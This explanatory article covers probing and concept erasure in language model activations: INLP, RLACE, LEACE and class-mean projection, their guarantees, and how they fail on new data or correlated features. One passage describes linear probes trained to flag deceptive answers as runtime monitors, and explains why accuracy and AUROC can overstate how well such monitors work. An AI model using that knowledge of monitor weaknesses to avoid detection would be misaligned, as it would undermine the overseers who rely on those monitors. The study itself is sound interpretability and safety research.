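# How well concept erasure and probing subspaces in language models generalise to new data

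## Finding a concept in a model's activations, and removing it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a property of the text, such as the gender of the person it describes, often corresponds to a particular direction among those numbers. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict the property from these numbers. In concept erasure, the researcher changes the numbers so that such a classifier fails. Both techniques estimate the direction from labelled examples, called the fitting data. They often work less well on new text, and how much less depends on how that text differs from the fitting data.

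### Activations and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Each activation has 768 numbers in the smaller standard version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. A concept is any property with labelled values, such as gender, part of speech, or whether a statement is true.

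Research on erasure repeatedly uses the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 short English biographies collected from the web, covering 28 occupations. People usually write such biographies in the third person, so the pronouns gave a likely gender for each subject. This label has only two values, which leaves some people out, as the paper acknowledges. The original task was to predict occupation. For example, the biography of an invented nurse, Nancy Lee, opens by naming her job, and the classifier must predict "nurse" from only the remaining sentences, which describe her degree and her experience in patient support. Those sentences also reveal her gender, through "she" and "Nancy".

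BERT places a marker at the start of every text, and its activation at that marker represents each biography as one point in a space of 768 dimensions. A linear probe for gender is then a vector of 768 weights, w, and a constant, b. It computes the score w·x + b for an activation x and outputs "woman" if the score is positive and "man" if it is negative. Training adjusts w and b until the outputs match the labels as well as possible. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the probe measures how far along it each biography lies. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers for gender on these activations and reached an accuracy of 99.32%.

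That figure is obviously high, but many are harder to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without a comparison. The simplest comparison is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most frequent label. In the biographies this is about 53.5% for gender and 30% for occupation, where nearly a third of the subjects are professors. An accuracy of 55% would therefore be barely above the baseline for gender but well above it for occupation.

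Belinkov also warns against reading too much into a probe's success. The probe is trained separately from the language model, so a high score shows that the activations carry information about gender, but not that the model uses it. Erasure can test whether it does, because the researcher can remove the information and see what changes.

### Projection

To remove a direction from an activation, one subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it. If w has length 1, the new activation is

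x′ = x − (x·w)w.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations had only two dimensions and that the average activation was (2, 1) for women's biographies and (−1, −3) for men's. Subtracting the men's average from the women's gives (3, 4), which becomes w = (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. For the women's average, x·w = 2, and subtracting 2w leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the men's average, x·w = −3, and subtracting −3w also leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the two groups now have the same average. This procedure removes only the part of each activation that lies along w, but any other information in that part is lost too.

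A method may find several directions instead of one. These directions span a concept subspace, which the eraser projects out of the activations.

After a projection, any probe that used w alone is useless, because w·x′ is zero for every text. This is weak evidence that gender has been removed, since a different probe may find it along another direction. Researchers therefore train a new probe on the changed activations and measure its accuracy, which is called the leakage. Another approach that Ravfogel and colleagues tried shows why the new probe is needed. They retrained BERT itself to defeat a gender classifier that trained alongside it. That classifier ended close to chance, but new classifiers trained afterwards on the same activations recovered gender more than 99% of the time.

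### Four ways to choose what to remove

The best-known method is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). One trains a linear classifier for the concept, projects its direction out of all the activations, and repeats both steps on what remains until no new classifier beats the majority baseline. The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors that have no component along its weights. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers for BERT's activations on the biographies.

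Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) argue in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that INLP has to remove so many directions because it commonly uses a support vector machine as its classifier. This classifier finds the widest gap between two groups of points, so the points near the border determine its direction and most of each group has little or no influence. After INLP removes that direction, most of the women's biographies may still lie apart from most of the men's.

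Haghighatkhah and colleagues' own method, class-mean projection, uses every point. It takes the average activation of each class and removes the direction that joins the averages, as in the two-dimensional example above. Separating n classes takes n − 1 projections, so two classes need only one. On word vectors (fixed lists of numbers, one per word, from a simpler kind of model than BERT), one projection was enough to keep linear classifiers from predicting gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15. The method's weakness is that a few extreme examples can pull an average away from the centre of its class. The paper describes a variant that resists outliers by using a many-dimensional version of the median, but finding that median exactly takes too much computation for vectors of several hundred dimensions, and the paper recommends the plain mean in practice.

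A third approach treats erasure as a contest. In RLACE, the method of *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, the researcher decides how many directions, k, to remove, and then looks for the projection that leaves even the best linear classifier with the largest possible error:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ).

Here xₙ is an activation and yₙ its label, θ holds the classifier's weights, P is a projection that removes k directions, and ℓ measures the classifier's error. The method holds P fixed and adjusts θ slightly to predict gender better, then holds θ fixed and adjusts P slightly to make the prediction worse, and repeats. An adjusted P is generally no longer a projection, so the method allows a wider set of matrices that includes weighted averages of projections, and moves P back into that set after each adjustment.

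LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) removes a concept without a search. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions that correlate with the labels, and undoes the rescaling. This is the smallest average change to the activations that leaves a linear classifier no better than a constant guess at predicting the labels. Activations from which no linear classifier can beat a constant guess are called linearly guarded. The next section gives the formula and the proof, and examines which data they cover.

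Ravfogel and colleagues compared INLP with RLACE on the biographies. An eraser should remove information about gender and preserve information about occupation, so they measured how well a classifier could still predict each.

| BERT activations for the biographies | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.32% | 79.14% |
| INLP, 1 direction removed | 98.98% | 79.09% |
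| INLP, 100 directions removed | 53.21% | 71.94% |
| RLACE, 1 direction removed | 52.48% | 78.86% |
| Majority baseline | 53.52% | 30.0% |

INLP eventually reaches the baseline, but occupation accuracy falls by seven points. RLACE reaches it by removing one direction, with almost no loss of accuracy. The choice of method therefore matters a great deal, even for the same concept, model and texts. All four methods guard only against linear classifiers. On word vectors, small nonlinear networks still recovered gender after erasure, with 85.0% accuracy after INLP and above 90% after RLACE.

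### What people use these tools for

Reducing bias was the first large application. De-Arteaga and colleagues had tried deleting first names and gendered pronouns before training an occupation classifier. For each occupation, they subtracted the share of men that the classifier labelled correctly from the same share for women. This gap tended to favour whichever gender dominated the occupation. In a classifier built on word vectors, the gap's correlation with the percentage of women in the occupation was 0.86 with names and pronouns present and still 0.71 without them, evidently because other words also indicate gender.

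An eraser works on the activations, where all those cues end up. Using LEACE, Belrose and colleagues reduced the typical size of the gap in a BERT-based classifier from 0.198 to 0.084, while occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the occupation classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose back to 0.158. Hiding gender from a linear probe is related to treating the genders equally, but does not guarantee it.

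Researchers also use erasers to test whether a model relies on a concept. They remove a concept such as part of speech from the activations, let the model continue its computation, and measure how much worse it predicts words. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 as amnesic probing, using INLP as the eraser. When Belrose and colleagues repeated it on BERT, erasing part of speech did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, so much of its effect may have had nothing to do with part of speech. They found a similar discrepancy in LLaMA, a family of larger language models from Meta, when they erased part of speech at every layer. The prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older eraser, while removing random directions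 changed nothing. The model does seem to depend on part of speech, but less than the older eraser's result would suggest.

The application most directly relevant to AI safety uses probes without erasure. A researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive answers, trains a probe to tell them apart, and runs it while the model is in use, so that a high score raises an alarm. Accuracy is a poor measure of such a monitor because, if one answer in a hundred is deceptive, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time.

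The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The deceptive answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

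AUROC does not depend on how rare deception is or on the alarm threshold. This makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can also overstate how well they would work as monitors. A monitor needs a threshold, and people have to choose it using the data they already have. If all the scores rise by the same amount on new text, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but there are more false alarms.

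### Three meanings of "new data"

A claim that a probe or eraser "generalises" can mean several things, and the tests behind it differ a lot in difficulty.

The mildest test uses new samples from the same source. De-Arteaga and colleagues split their biographies at random within each occupation, with 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, fit the concept subspace on the first of these parts, train the probe on the second and compute the score on the third. They point out that earlier studies of erasure often fitted the eraser and trained the probe on the same examples. Such results are weak evidence of how well the eraser would work on biographies that weren't used to fit it.

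A harder test uses classes that were absent from the fitting data. The test biographies may describe new people, but each person's gender is still one of the two labels used to fit the eraser. With speaker identity in voice recordings, every new speaker is a new class. An eraser fitted on forty speakers removes the directions that distinguish those forty, but a forty-first may differ from them in some other direction. The same problem would arise if someone fitted an eraser on the 28 occupations in the biography dataset and then applied it to occupations outside that set, such as plumber or judge.

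Finally, the new data may come from a different dataset or context, with different topics, a different style or different correlations between the concept and the rest of the text. This is called a distribution shift. Ravfogel and colleagues list it among the limits of INLP, which assumes that the fitting data are plentiful and come from the same distribution as the data it is used on. They describe this condition as hard to meet in practice. When they analysed a version of the occupation classifier that works on word counts, they found that INLP changed the weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" the most. First-person biographies would contain few of these words, so an eraser that had learned mainly from them might miss the subtler cues that remain.

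A shift can occur even within a single dataset. Guardedness is a property of the whole collection of biographies, so gender may be unpredictable across all of them but still predictable among the nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues allow for this by training each INLP classifier on one randomly chosen occupation.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Naowarat and colleagues found that LEACE kept gender leakage within about five points of the majority baseline on new biographies, but in HuBERT, a speech model, it left a lot of information about speakers who were absent from the fitting data. Even an eraser that worked on new speakers might fail on telephone calls if it was fitted only on audiobooks.

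## What the mathematics guarantees, and for which data

LEACE comes with a proof that no linear probe can recover an erased concept from data that share certain averages with the fitting data. Data from new speakers have different averages, so LEACE's failure on them doesn't contradict the proof.

### Linear guardedness and equal averages

For a concept with two values, z = 1 and z = 0, p is the share of texts with z = 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes. A linear probe gives a text with activations x the score w·x + b, and a loss function measures how far that score is from the label. The activations linearly guard the concept if, for every convex loss function, no w and b give a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which is a probe with w = 0. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses.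 Cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, is convex.

*LEACE* proves that activations guard a concept in this sense exactly when all the concept's classes have the same average activation.

Suppose first that μ₁ = μ₀. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score (this is Jensen's inequality). The average scores are w·μ₁ + b and w·μ₀ + b, which are now the same number, c. The probe's average loss is therefore at least

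p ℓ(c, 1) + (1 − p) ℓ(c, 0),

where ℓ is the loss for a given score and label. But this is the loss from guessing c for every text, so for any probe there is a constant guess at least as good.

Now suppose that the averages differ. Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess gives every text the probability p of having label 1. Starting from there, the gradient of the average loss with respect to w is

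average of (p − z)x = p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁).

This isn't zero, so moving w slightly towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, and some probe beats the constant guess.

The same expression with its sign reversed is the covariance between the activation and the label. In a post on a variant of LEACE, EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, derives this from the definition of covariance:

Cov(x, z) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

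Guardedness, equal averages and zero covariance are therefore equivalent. With more than two classes, the average of each class must equal the overall average.

The theorem covers only convex losses, which excludes accuracy. Suppose three quarters of women's biographies have a score of 1 and the rest −3, while three quarters of men's have −1 and the rest 3. Both averages are zero, so logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess. Yet the rule "positive means woman" is right for three quarters of each group. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of erasure in image models, makes the same point about AUROC, which would be 9/16 in this example. A probe trained in the usual way wouldn't find this rule, but "no linear classifier can predict the concept" is a slightly stronger claim than the theorem supports. Even when the averages are equal, nonlinear probes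 can also use any other difference between the classes, such as their spread.

### The formula

If an eraser multiplies each activation by a matrix P, and perhaps adds a constant, the covariance with the label becomes P Cov(x, z). The eraser therefore guards the concept exactly when P sends Cov(x, z) to zero, which for two classes means sending μ₁ − μ₀ to zero. Many matrices do this, including the class-mean projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, which therefore has the same guarantee as LEACE. The zero matrix does too, but it also removes everything else in the activations.

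Among these erasers, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change:

x′ = x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all the activations, and the other symbols belong to LEACE's three steps:

1. **Whitening.** W is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix. Multiplying x − μ by W rescales it so that the activations have variance 1 in every direction and no two directions correlate.
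2. **Projection.** Q keeps only the part of the whitened activation that lies along the direction correlated with the label. For k classes there can be up to k − 1 such directions.
3. **Un-whitening.** W⁺ converts that part back to the original scale, and LEACE subtracts it from x.

An example in *LEACE* shows why whitening helps. It has four activations of two numbers each: (1, 2) and (−1, 0) with label +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) with label −1. The class averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which differ only in the second number. The class-mean projection sets the second number to zero in all four activations, which moves them by an average squared distance of 2.

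But the second number is always the first number plus the label, so only part of it concerns the concept. After whitening, the component that correlates with the label is the second number minus the first, which equals the label. LEACE subtracts only this amount from the second number, so the four points become (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both classes now average (0, 0), and the average squared change is 1.

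For two classes, LEACE and the class-mean projection both subtract along the direction μ₁ − μ₀. Whitening affects only how much LEACE subtracts from each activation.

### Which averages?

If a researcher knew the true class averages and covariance across all the biographies a source could produce, LEACE would guard gender in new biographies from that source. In practice, she estimates both from n labelled examples. The theorem still holds exactly, but only for the distribution made up of those n examples.

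Testing an eraser on the examples used to fit it does not show how well it works on new data. Suppose a researcher erases the concept from those examples and trains a logistic probe on them until it reaches the lowest possible loss. The best w is zero, so the probe gives every text the same score. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it is exactly 0.5. He et al. obtained this value in every such test, across seven combinations of dataset and image model. The algebra guarantees this result, however badly the eraser works on other images.

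If the probe was trained on the examples used to fit the eraser, testing it on new texts doesn't solve the problem, because its weights are still zero and it scores at the baseline on any test set. Naowarat and colleagues point out that studies of erasure have often used the same examples for the eraser and the probe, which guarantees that LEACE has zero leakage. They name the original LEACE paper as one of these studies. That paper reports that LEACE was the only method to reduce the accuracy of gender prediction on the BERT biographies to chance. This result is a useful check on the code, but it isn't evidence that LEACE would hide gender in biographies that weren't used to fit it. The paper's comparison of how much each method changes the activations is still informative.

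The relevant averages can change even when the text doesn't. Erasing a concept at one layer of a model changes the next layer's inputs, and therefore its activations. Erasers fitted separately to every layer of the unmodified model may therefore fail when they are all applied together. The procedure in *LEACE* for erasing a concept from a whole model avoids this by fitting the erasers in order. It fits and applies the first layer's eraser, computes the second layer's activations from the result, and then fits the second eraser.

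The problem is usually more serious with text from a different source. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, the averages for women's and men's biographies differed by (3, 4), and the eraser removed the direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that on another website they differ by (4, 3). Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) leaves a difference of (1.12, −0.84). Its length is 1.4, compared with 5 before erasure, so a new probe could still use it. Collecting more biographies from the first website wouldn't help, because the eraser already removes the right direction for that website. The direction can change when, for example, gender correlates with different topics on the two websites.

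### How much remains on new samples

Even when new texts come from exactly the same source, the eraser uses only an estimate of the right direction. He et al. work out roughly how much of the concept this leaves behind, using whitened coordinates, in which the activations within each class have a variance of about 1 in every direction.

Let δ be the true difference between the class averages. The researcher estimates it from n examples and gets δ + ξ, where ξ is the estimation error. The average of the np examples with label 1 has a variance of 1/(np) in each coordinate, and the average of the other n(1 − p) has a variance of 1/(n(1 − p)). The variance of the difference is the sum of the two, so each coordinate of ξ has variance

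1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p)).

The eraser applies a projection, R, that removes the estimated direction, so R(δ + ξ) = 0. On new text, the difference between the class averages goes from δ to

Rδ = −Rξ.

What remains is the estimation error itself, except for the part of it that lies along the estimated direction. That leaves d − 1 coordinates, where d is the number of dimensions, so the squared length of the remaining difference is about

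(d − 1)/(np(1 − p)).

This expression does not contain the true difference δ. As long as δ is large compared with the estimation error, erasure therefore leaves no more of a concept that was easy to detect beforehand than of one that was harder to detect.

To turn this into an AUROC, suppose that both classes have normal distributions and that a probe scores texts along the remaining difference, whose length is g. The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one then has mean g and variance 2. The probability that it is above zero is Φ(g/√2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Substituting for g gives

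AUROC ≈ Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p)))).

The table gives the results for activations with as many dimensions as BERT's (d = 768) and a concept present in half the texts (p = 0.5). The last column is for a probe that has to estimate the remaining direction from n labelled examples of its own, which shortens the usable difference by a factor of √2.

| Examples used to fit the eraser (n) | Squared difference left | AUROC, direction known | AUROC, direction estimated |
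|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.07 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

On this estimate, a thousand labelled examples could leave the concept quite easy to detect, even when erasing only a single direction. Getting the third column down to 0.51 would take about 2.4 million examples. The value in that column is higher when the activations have more dimensions or the concept is rarer. With 10,000 examples, it rises from 0.65 to 0.82 if the activations have 4,096 dimensions, and to 0.74 if they have 768 but only a tenth of the texts have the concept. For a rare concept, np(1 − p) is close to the number of positive examples, so adding negative ones hardly helps.

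### How far to trust the estimate

He and colleagues call this an order-of-magnitude argument and use the AUROC only as a rough upper reference, mainly because a real attacker has to find the remaining direction from labelled data. The same reason underlies the table's last column. An attacker with fewer examples than the eraser had would do worse than the figures in that column.

The derivation also treats the whitening as known, but LEACE has to estimate it from the same n examples, and for d = 768 the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. For two classes this probably matters less than it seems to, because errors in the whitening change how much LEACE subtracts from each activation but not the direction it subtracts along. As He and colleagues note, if two erasers remove the same single direction, an unregularised linear probe retrained to its optimum makes identical predictions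 after either one. Whitening errors could affect a regularised probe more.

The formula fails more seriously when the true difference is small compared with the estimation error. It can then give a larger difference after erasure than before, which is impossible because the projection can only shorten a vector in these coordinates. One experiment by He and colleagues comes close to this case. They erased the presence of a chest tube from X-ray activations, using a variant of LEACE that treats patients with and without a collapsed lung separately. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the eraser had only about 100 images with a tube to learn from. The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.98 for that many images, but a linear probe reached only 0.65. When they fitted the eraser on a set that included the test images, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.50, so estimation error seems to explain why the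 probe could still detect the tube after the original erasure.

The formula does better with their larger dataset of celebrity photographs. Each eraser learned from about 93,000 images, again with 768 dimensions. The formula gives 0.55 for an attribute that half the photographs have and 0.62 for one that 5% have. The linear attackers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the model. This is encouraging, but it's a loose check. The attackers had about a quarter as many examples as the erasers, which should have lowered their scores. On the other hand, the dataset has about 20 photographs of each person, and these are less informative than photographs of 20 different people, so the effective n was smaller than 93,000.

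Language data have the same problem, because neighbouring tokens in a text aren't independent either. The experiments that erased part of speech from LLaMA fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens, but the n in the formula would be lower than that.

### Fewer examples than dimensions

If n is smaller than d, the fitting examples can't vary in every direction. With 500 examples and 768 dimensions, there are at least 269 directions in which they don't vary. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so LEACE uses a pseudo-inverse, which rescales the directions that do vary and sets the others to zero. *LEACE* notes in its proof that the eraser leaves those other directions unchanged. This doesn't matter for the fitting examples, which are constant there, but the activations of new texts do vary in those directions, and any information about the concept they contain there remains after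 erasure.

The labels cause a second problem. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear function can almost always reproduce every label in the fitting data exactly, even if the labels are arbitrary. LEACE then has the same effect on those examples as the variant in the EleutherAI post, which knows the label of each text. For two classes, that variant is

x′ = x + (p − z)(μ₁ − μ₀).

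On the texts it was fitted to, LEACE shifts every text in a class by the same amount, so that the class averages become equal. It has no label for a new text, so it relies on the linear function that memorised the old labels. That function may predict the new label poorly, and LEACE then subtracts the wrong amount. The direction along which it subtracts is also only a rough estimate.

Testing on the examples used for fitting would not reveal any of this. Suppose someone labelled 500 biographies by tossing a coin. A linear probe fitted to BERT's activations could almost certainly separate heads from tails with an AUROC of 1. After LEACE, a new linear probe on the same biographies would score exactly 0.5, so LEACE would appear to have erased a concept even though the labels were random.

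## Why the fitted direction may not be the concept

Even with plenty of fitting data, the direction that a probe or eraser finds may be wrong for other text. Another property may have varied with the concept in the fitting data, or the activations may represent the concept along several directions that don't always give the same result.

### Two features that vary together

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers plus random noise. The first number, Z, is +1 for a woman's biography and −1 for a man's. The second, W, is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon. In the fitting data Z and W have a correlation of 0.8, so they agree in 90% of the biographies. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives similar figures for the real dataset, where 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men.

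The average activation is (1, 0.8) for women and (−1, −0.8) for men, so class-mean projection and LEACE both subtract along the direction (1, 0.8). Erasure therefore doesn't change the score of a probe with weights (−0.8, 1), which are at right angles to that direction. This is harmless in the fitting data because the score averages −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 for women and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for men, so it has zero covariance with gender.

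When the same eraser is applied to biographies in which gender and occupation are independent, W averages zero for both genders, so the score averages −0.8 for women and 0.8 for men. With the weights scaled to length 1, the gap is 1.6/√1.64, or about 1.25, compared with 2 before erasure. More than 60% of the gap remains, and a new probe can use it. For a correlation of ρ in the fitting data, the remaining gap is 2ρ/√(1 + ρ²), which is 0.39 when ρ = 0.2 and 0.89 when ρ = 0.5.

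An eraser that removed only the first number would work perfectly on the new biographies. But it would fail a leakage test on the original source, because a probe could predict gender from occupation with 90% accuracy. Testing on new samples from that source would therefore favour the eraser that fails on other data.

### Why a probe uses the other feature

If the activations represent gender noisily, occupation is extra evidence, so training gives it some weight. In the two-number example, suppose the noise in each number has variance σ². Linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear probe, then gives W 0.8σ²/(0.36 + σ²) times the weight it gives Z. This ratio is 0.59 when σ² = 1 and 0.17 when σ² = 0.1.

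The fitted direction also depends on the scale of each feature. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) analyses probes trained with the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights. If one feature varies five times as widely as another, it needs only a fifth of the weight to move the score by the same amount, so it incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty. Training therefore puts more weight on features with a large variance, even if they only correlate with the concept. When the classes are separable and the penalty is very small, the trained probe is close to the max-margin classifier that a support vector machine finds.

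In one simulation with 1,000 examples of 2,000 dimensions, one feature represented the label, and another, on five times the scale, agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. An ordinary logistic probe did badly on test data where the two features were independent, because it had used the larger feature for most training examples and fitted the other 10% through the noise dimensions. Whitening the activations before fitting the probe improved accuracy a lot.

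But whitening removes only the effect of scale. In the two-number example, the formula that Holstege and colleagues derive for a whitened probe gives the same relative weights as discriminant analysis. With a noise variance of 1, the correlated feature therefore still gets 0.59 times the weight of the concept feature. The noise variance in their simulation was only 0.01, which gives a ratio of about 0.02. Whitening would probably help less when the activations represent the concept less clearly.

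### When the concept alone is enough

One might expect a probe to ignore occupation if the gender features alone gave perfect accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that it may use occupation anyway. Their Lemma 3.1 concerns a max-margin probe and makes these assumptions:

- The activation divides into two separate blocks, the concept features z_p and the features z_m of some other task, such as predicting occupation. All features are centred at zero.
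- The concept features alone separate the concept's two classes perfectly with a linear boundary.
- Among the examples closest to the boundary of the best probe on z_p alone, the task features also separate the concept's two classes.

Under these assumptions, the max-margin probe on the whole activation gives the task features a weight other than zero.

The proof starts from the clean probe w·z_p, which uses only the concept features, and tilts it slightly:

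α(w·z_p) + ‖w‖√(1 − α²)(ε·z_m).

Here ε is a vector of length 1 that separates the closest examples by their task features, and α is slightly less than 1. The tilted probe's weight vector has the same length as the clean probe's. Tilting shrinks the first term of each closest example's score by a fraction 1 − α, but the second term adds an amount proportional to √(1 − α²). For α = 0.99 these factors are 0.01 and 0.14, so a small enough tilt always increases the closest examples' scores. The other examples already have larger margins, so the smallest margin grows. The clean probe was therefore not the max-margin probe.

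In this invented example, the first number is again the gender feature and the second is the occupation feature. Female nurses are at (1, 1), female surgeons at (2, −1), male surgeons at (−1, −1) and male nurses at (−2, 1). The gender feature alone separates women from men perfectly, with a margin of 1. But the largest possible margin, 1.34, comes from the weights (0.89, 0.45), where occupation has half the weight of gender.

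The probe tilts whatever the sizes of the four groups, even if half the nurses are men, because the third assumption concerns only the examples closest to the boundary. When the groups are equal in size, the class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the class-mean projection removes the right direction. That projection picks the wrong direction when occupation correlates with gender across the dataset, whereas a max-margin probe can also do so because of where a few examples lie.

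### Damage to the task

INLP projects out the direction of a probe like this one. In the example, that moves female nurses to (−0.2, 0.4) and male nurses to (−0.8, 1.6). Suppose an occupation classifier uses only the second number. Before erasure, it gave all nurses the same score. Erasure makes its score depend on gender, with male nurses scoring four times as high as female nurses.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this mixing follows generally from the lemma and that later INLP steps can't reverse it. Each further step can only shorten the activations, and enough steps may remove all the information needed for the task.

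To see whether this happens in real models, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so that the resulting task classifiers did not use it. INLP should have left the accuracy of these classifiers unchanged. They then fitted INLP on datasets in which the task and concept labels agreed in a share κ of the examples, from 0.5 (no correlation) upwards. They also made a synthetic dataset, which used word vectors instead of RoBERTa.

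| Text | Task | Concept to erase | Task accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | Does the second contradict the first? | Negation words | About 50% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Tweets | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Tweets | Is the sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60% for every κ above 0.5 |
| Synthetic sentences | Is there a number word? | Sentence length | 50% for every κ, sooner when κ is higher |

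After INLP, several of these classifiers did no better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. The classifiers stayed fixed while INLP changed their inputs. Retraining them after each projection made the drop in accuracy smaller, but it was still more than 20% when κ was above 0.8, in the three datasets for which the paper reports this test.

Stopping INLP as soon as task accuracy started to drop did not solve the problem. In the synthetic data, the researchers could change a sentence's length by adding or removing filler words. With κ = 0.8, accuracy first dropped at iteration 27, and by then such an edit changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP started.

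These results also weaken the case for amnesic probing, since performance dropped after erasure even though the classifiers hadn't used the concept.

Probes could also appear to detect a concept that the activations did not represent. On activations from the classifiers trained without the concept, a probe for negation scored about 50% when κ was 0.5, but its accuracy rose as κ increased. A researcher with correlated data would have concluded that the activations represented negation, although the probe was using features of contradiction.

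However, Kumar and colleagues trained each probe in the RoBERTa experiments for only one pass over the data, at a low learning rate. That may have been too little training to detect a weak feature, so an accuracy of 50% doesn't establish that negation was absent. A better-trained probe might have found negation itself, and INLP might then have done less damage.

### Adversarial removal

Kumar and colleagues prove that adversarial removal, which retrains the model to defeat a probe, can fail for a similar reason. A model that keeps some of the concept can give the probe the same accuracy as a model that keeps none, while giving the task classifier a wider margin. Under further assumptions, training moves away from the model that keeps none of the concept.

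In the experiment on sentence pairs, the probe's accuracy fell only to about κ, not to 50%. We would expect this even if removal were perfect, because the features of contradiction predict negation with that accuracy. But a model that still represented negation could give the same accuracy, so the probe can't show whether removal succeeded.

For this reason Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score, which measures whether the task classifier uses the concept. It is based on minority examples, the ones where the usual correlation is reversed, such as contradictions without negation words:

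score = |1 − A/A*|.

A is the accuracy of the classifier under test on the minority examples, and A* is the same measure for a clean classifier, trained on data with only one value of the concept. If A* is 80% and A is 60%, the score is 0.25. A score of zero means the two classifiers do equally well.

Adversarial removal lowered this score on the sentence pairs but left it well above zero. It made no significant difference on either set of tweets. On the synthetic sentences, ordinary training gave a score of zero, and adversarial removal raised it. Adversarial removal also raised the score of classifiers that started out clean.

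They compared the score with the effect of editing the concept in the synthetic sentences, and found correlations of 0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise. This is encouraging, although judging by the reported p-values, each correlation is based on only about six points. The score can also be high when the classifier isn't using the concept, because an eraser that destroys the task features leaves the classifier guessing, which lowers its accuracy on minority examples. The score is therefore easier to interpret alongside the classifier's overall accuracy.

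### How much this matters in practice

Shauli Ravfogel, the first author of the INLP and RLACE papers, responded to this criticism in an online discussion. He accepts that both methods rely on correlation and that one can construct cases where INLP finds a subspace very different from the true one. But he says the methods are effective in practice and that there are ways to measure how robust the subspace is.

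The results on the biographies partly support him, since INLP reduced occupation accuracy by only seven points. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP classifier within a single occupation, where occupation can't help predict gender. In the two-number example, comparing female nurses with male nurses gives a difference of (2, 0), which is the right direction. Training this way requires labels for the other property, and it works only for properties the researcher has thought of.

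Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) say in *MANCE*, a paper on a newer eraser than INLP, that erasure is hard because activations encode many other concepts, which often correlate with the one to be removed. Goldberg and Elazar also co-authored INLP.

The best evidence on how strongly this affects probes in more recent language models comes from Klein, who trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. He first argues that a score can have a perfect AUROC for a concept and still depend on another property. Let T be the concept and N the other property, each 0 or 1. The scores T and T + αN, with α between 0 and 1, both rank every positive example above every negative one, so both have an AUROC of 1, even though the second changes whenever N does.

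In one experiment, the concept was occupation (surgeon or nurse), and in 90% of the training biographies the surgeons were one gender and the nurses the other. Of 70 probes on Qwen's activations, 65 were statistically equivalent to the best one, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Klein then had a language model change only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in each test biography to those of the other gender. Depending on the probe, this moved the occupation score by between 9% and 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores.

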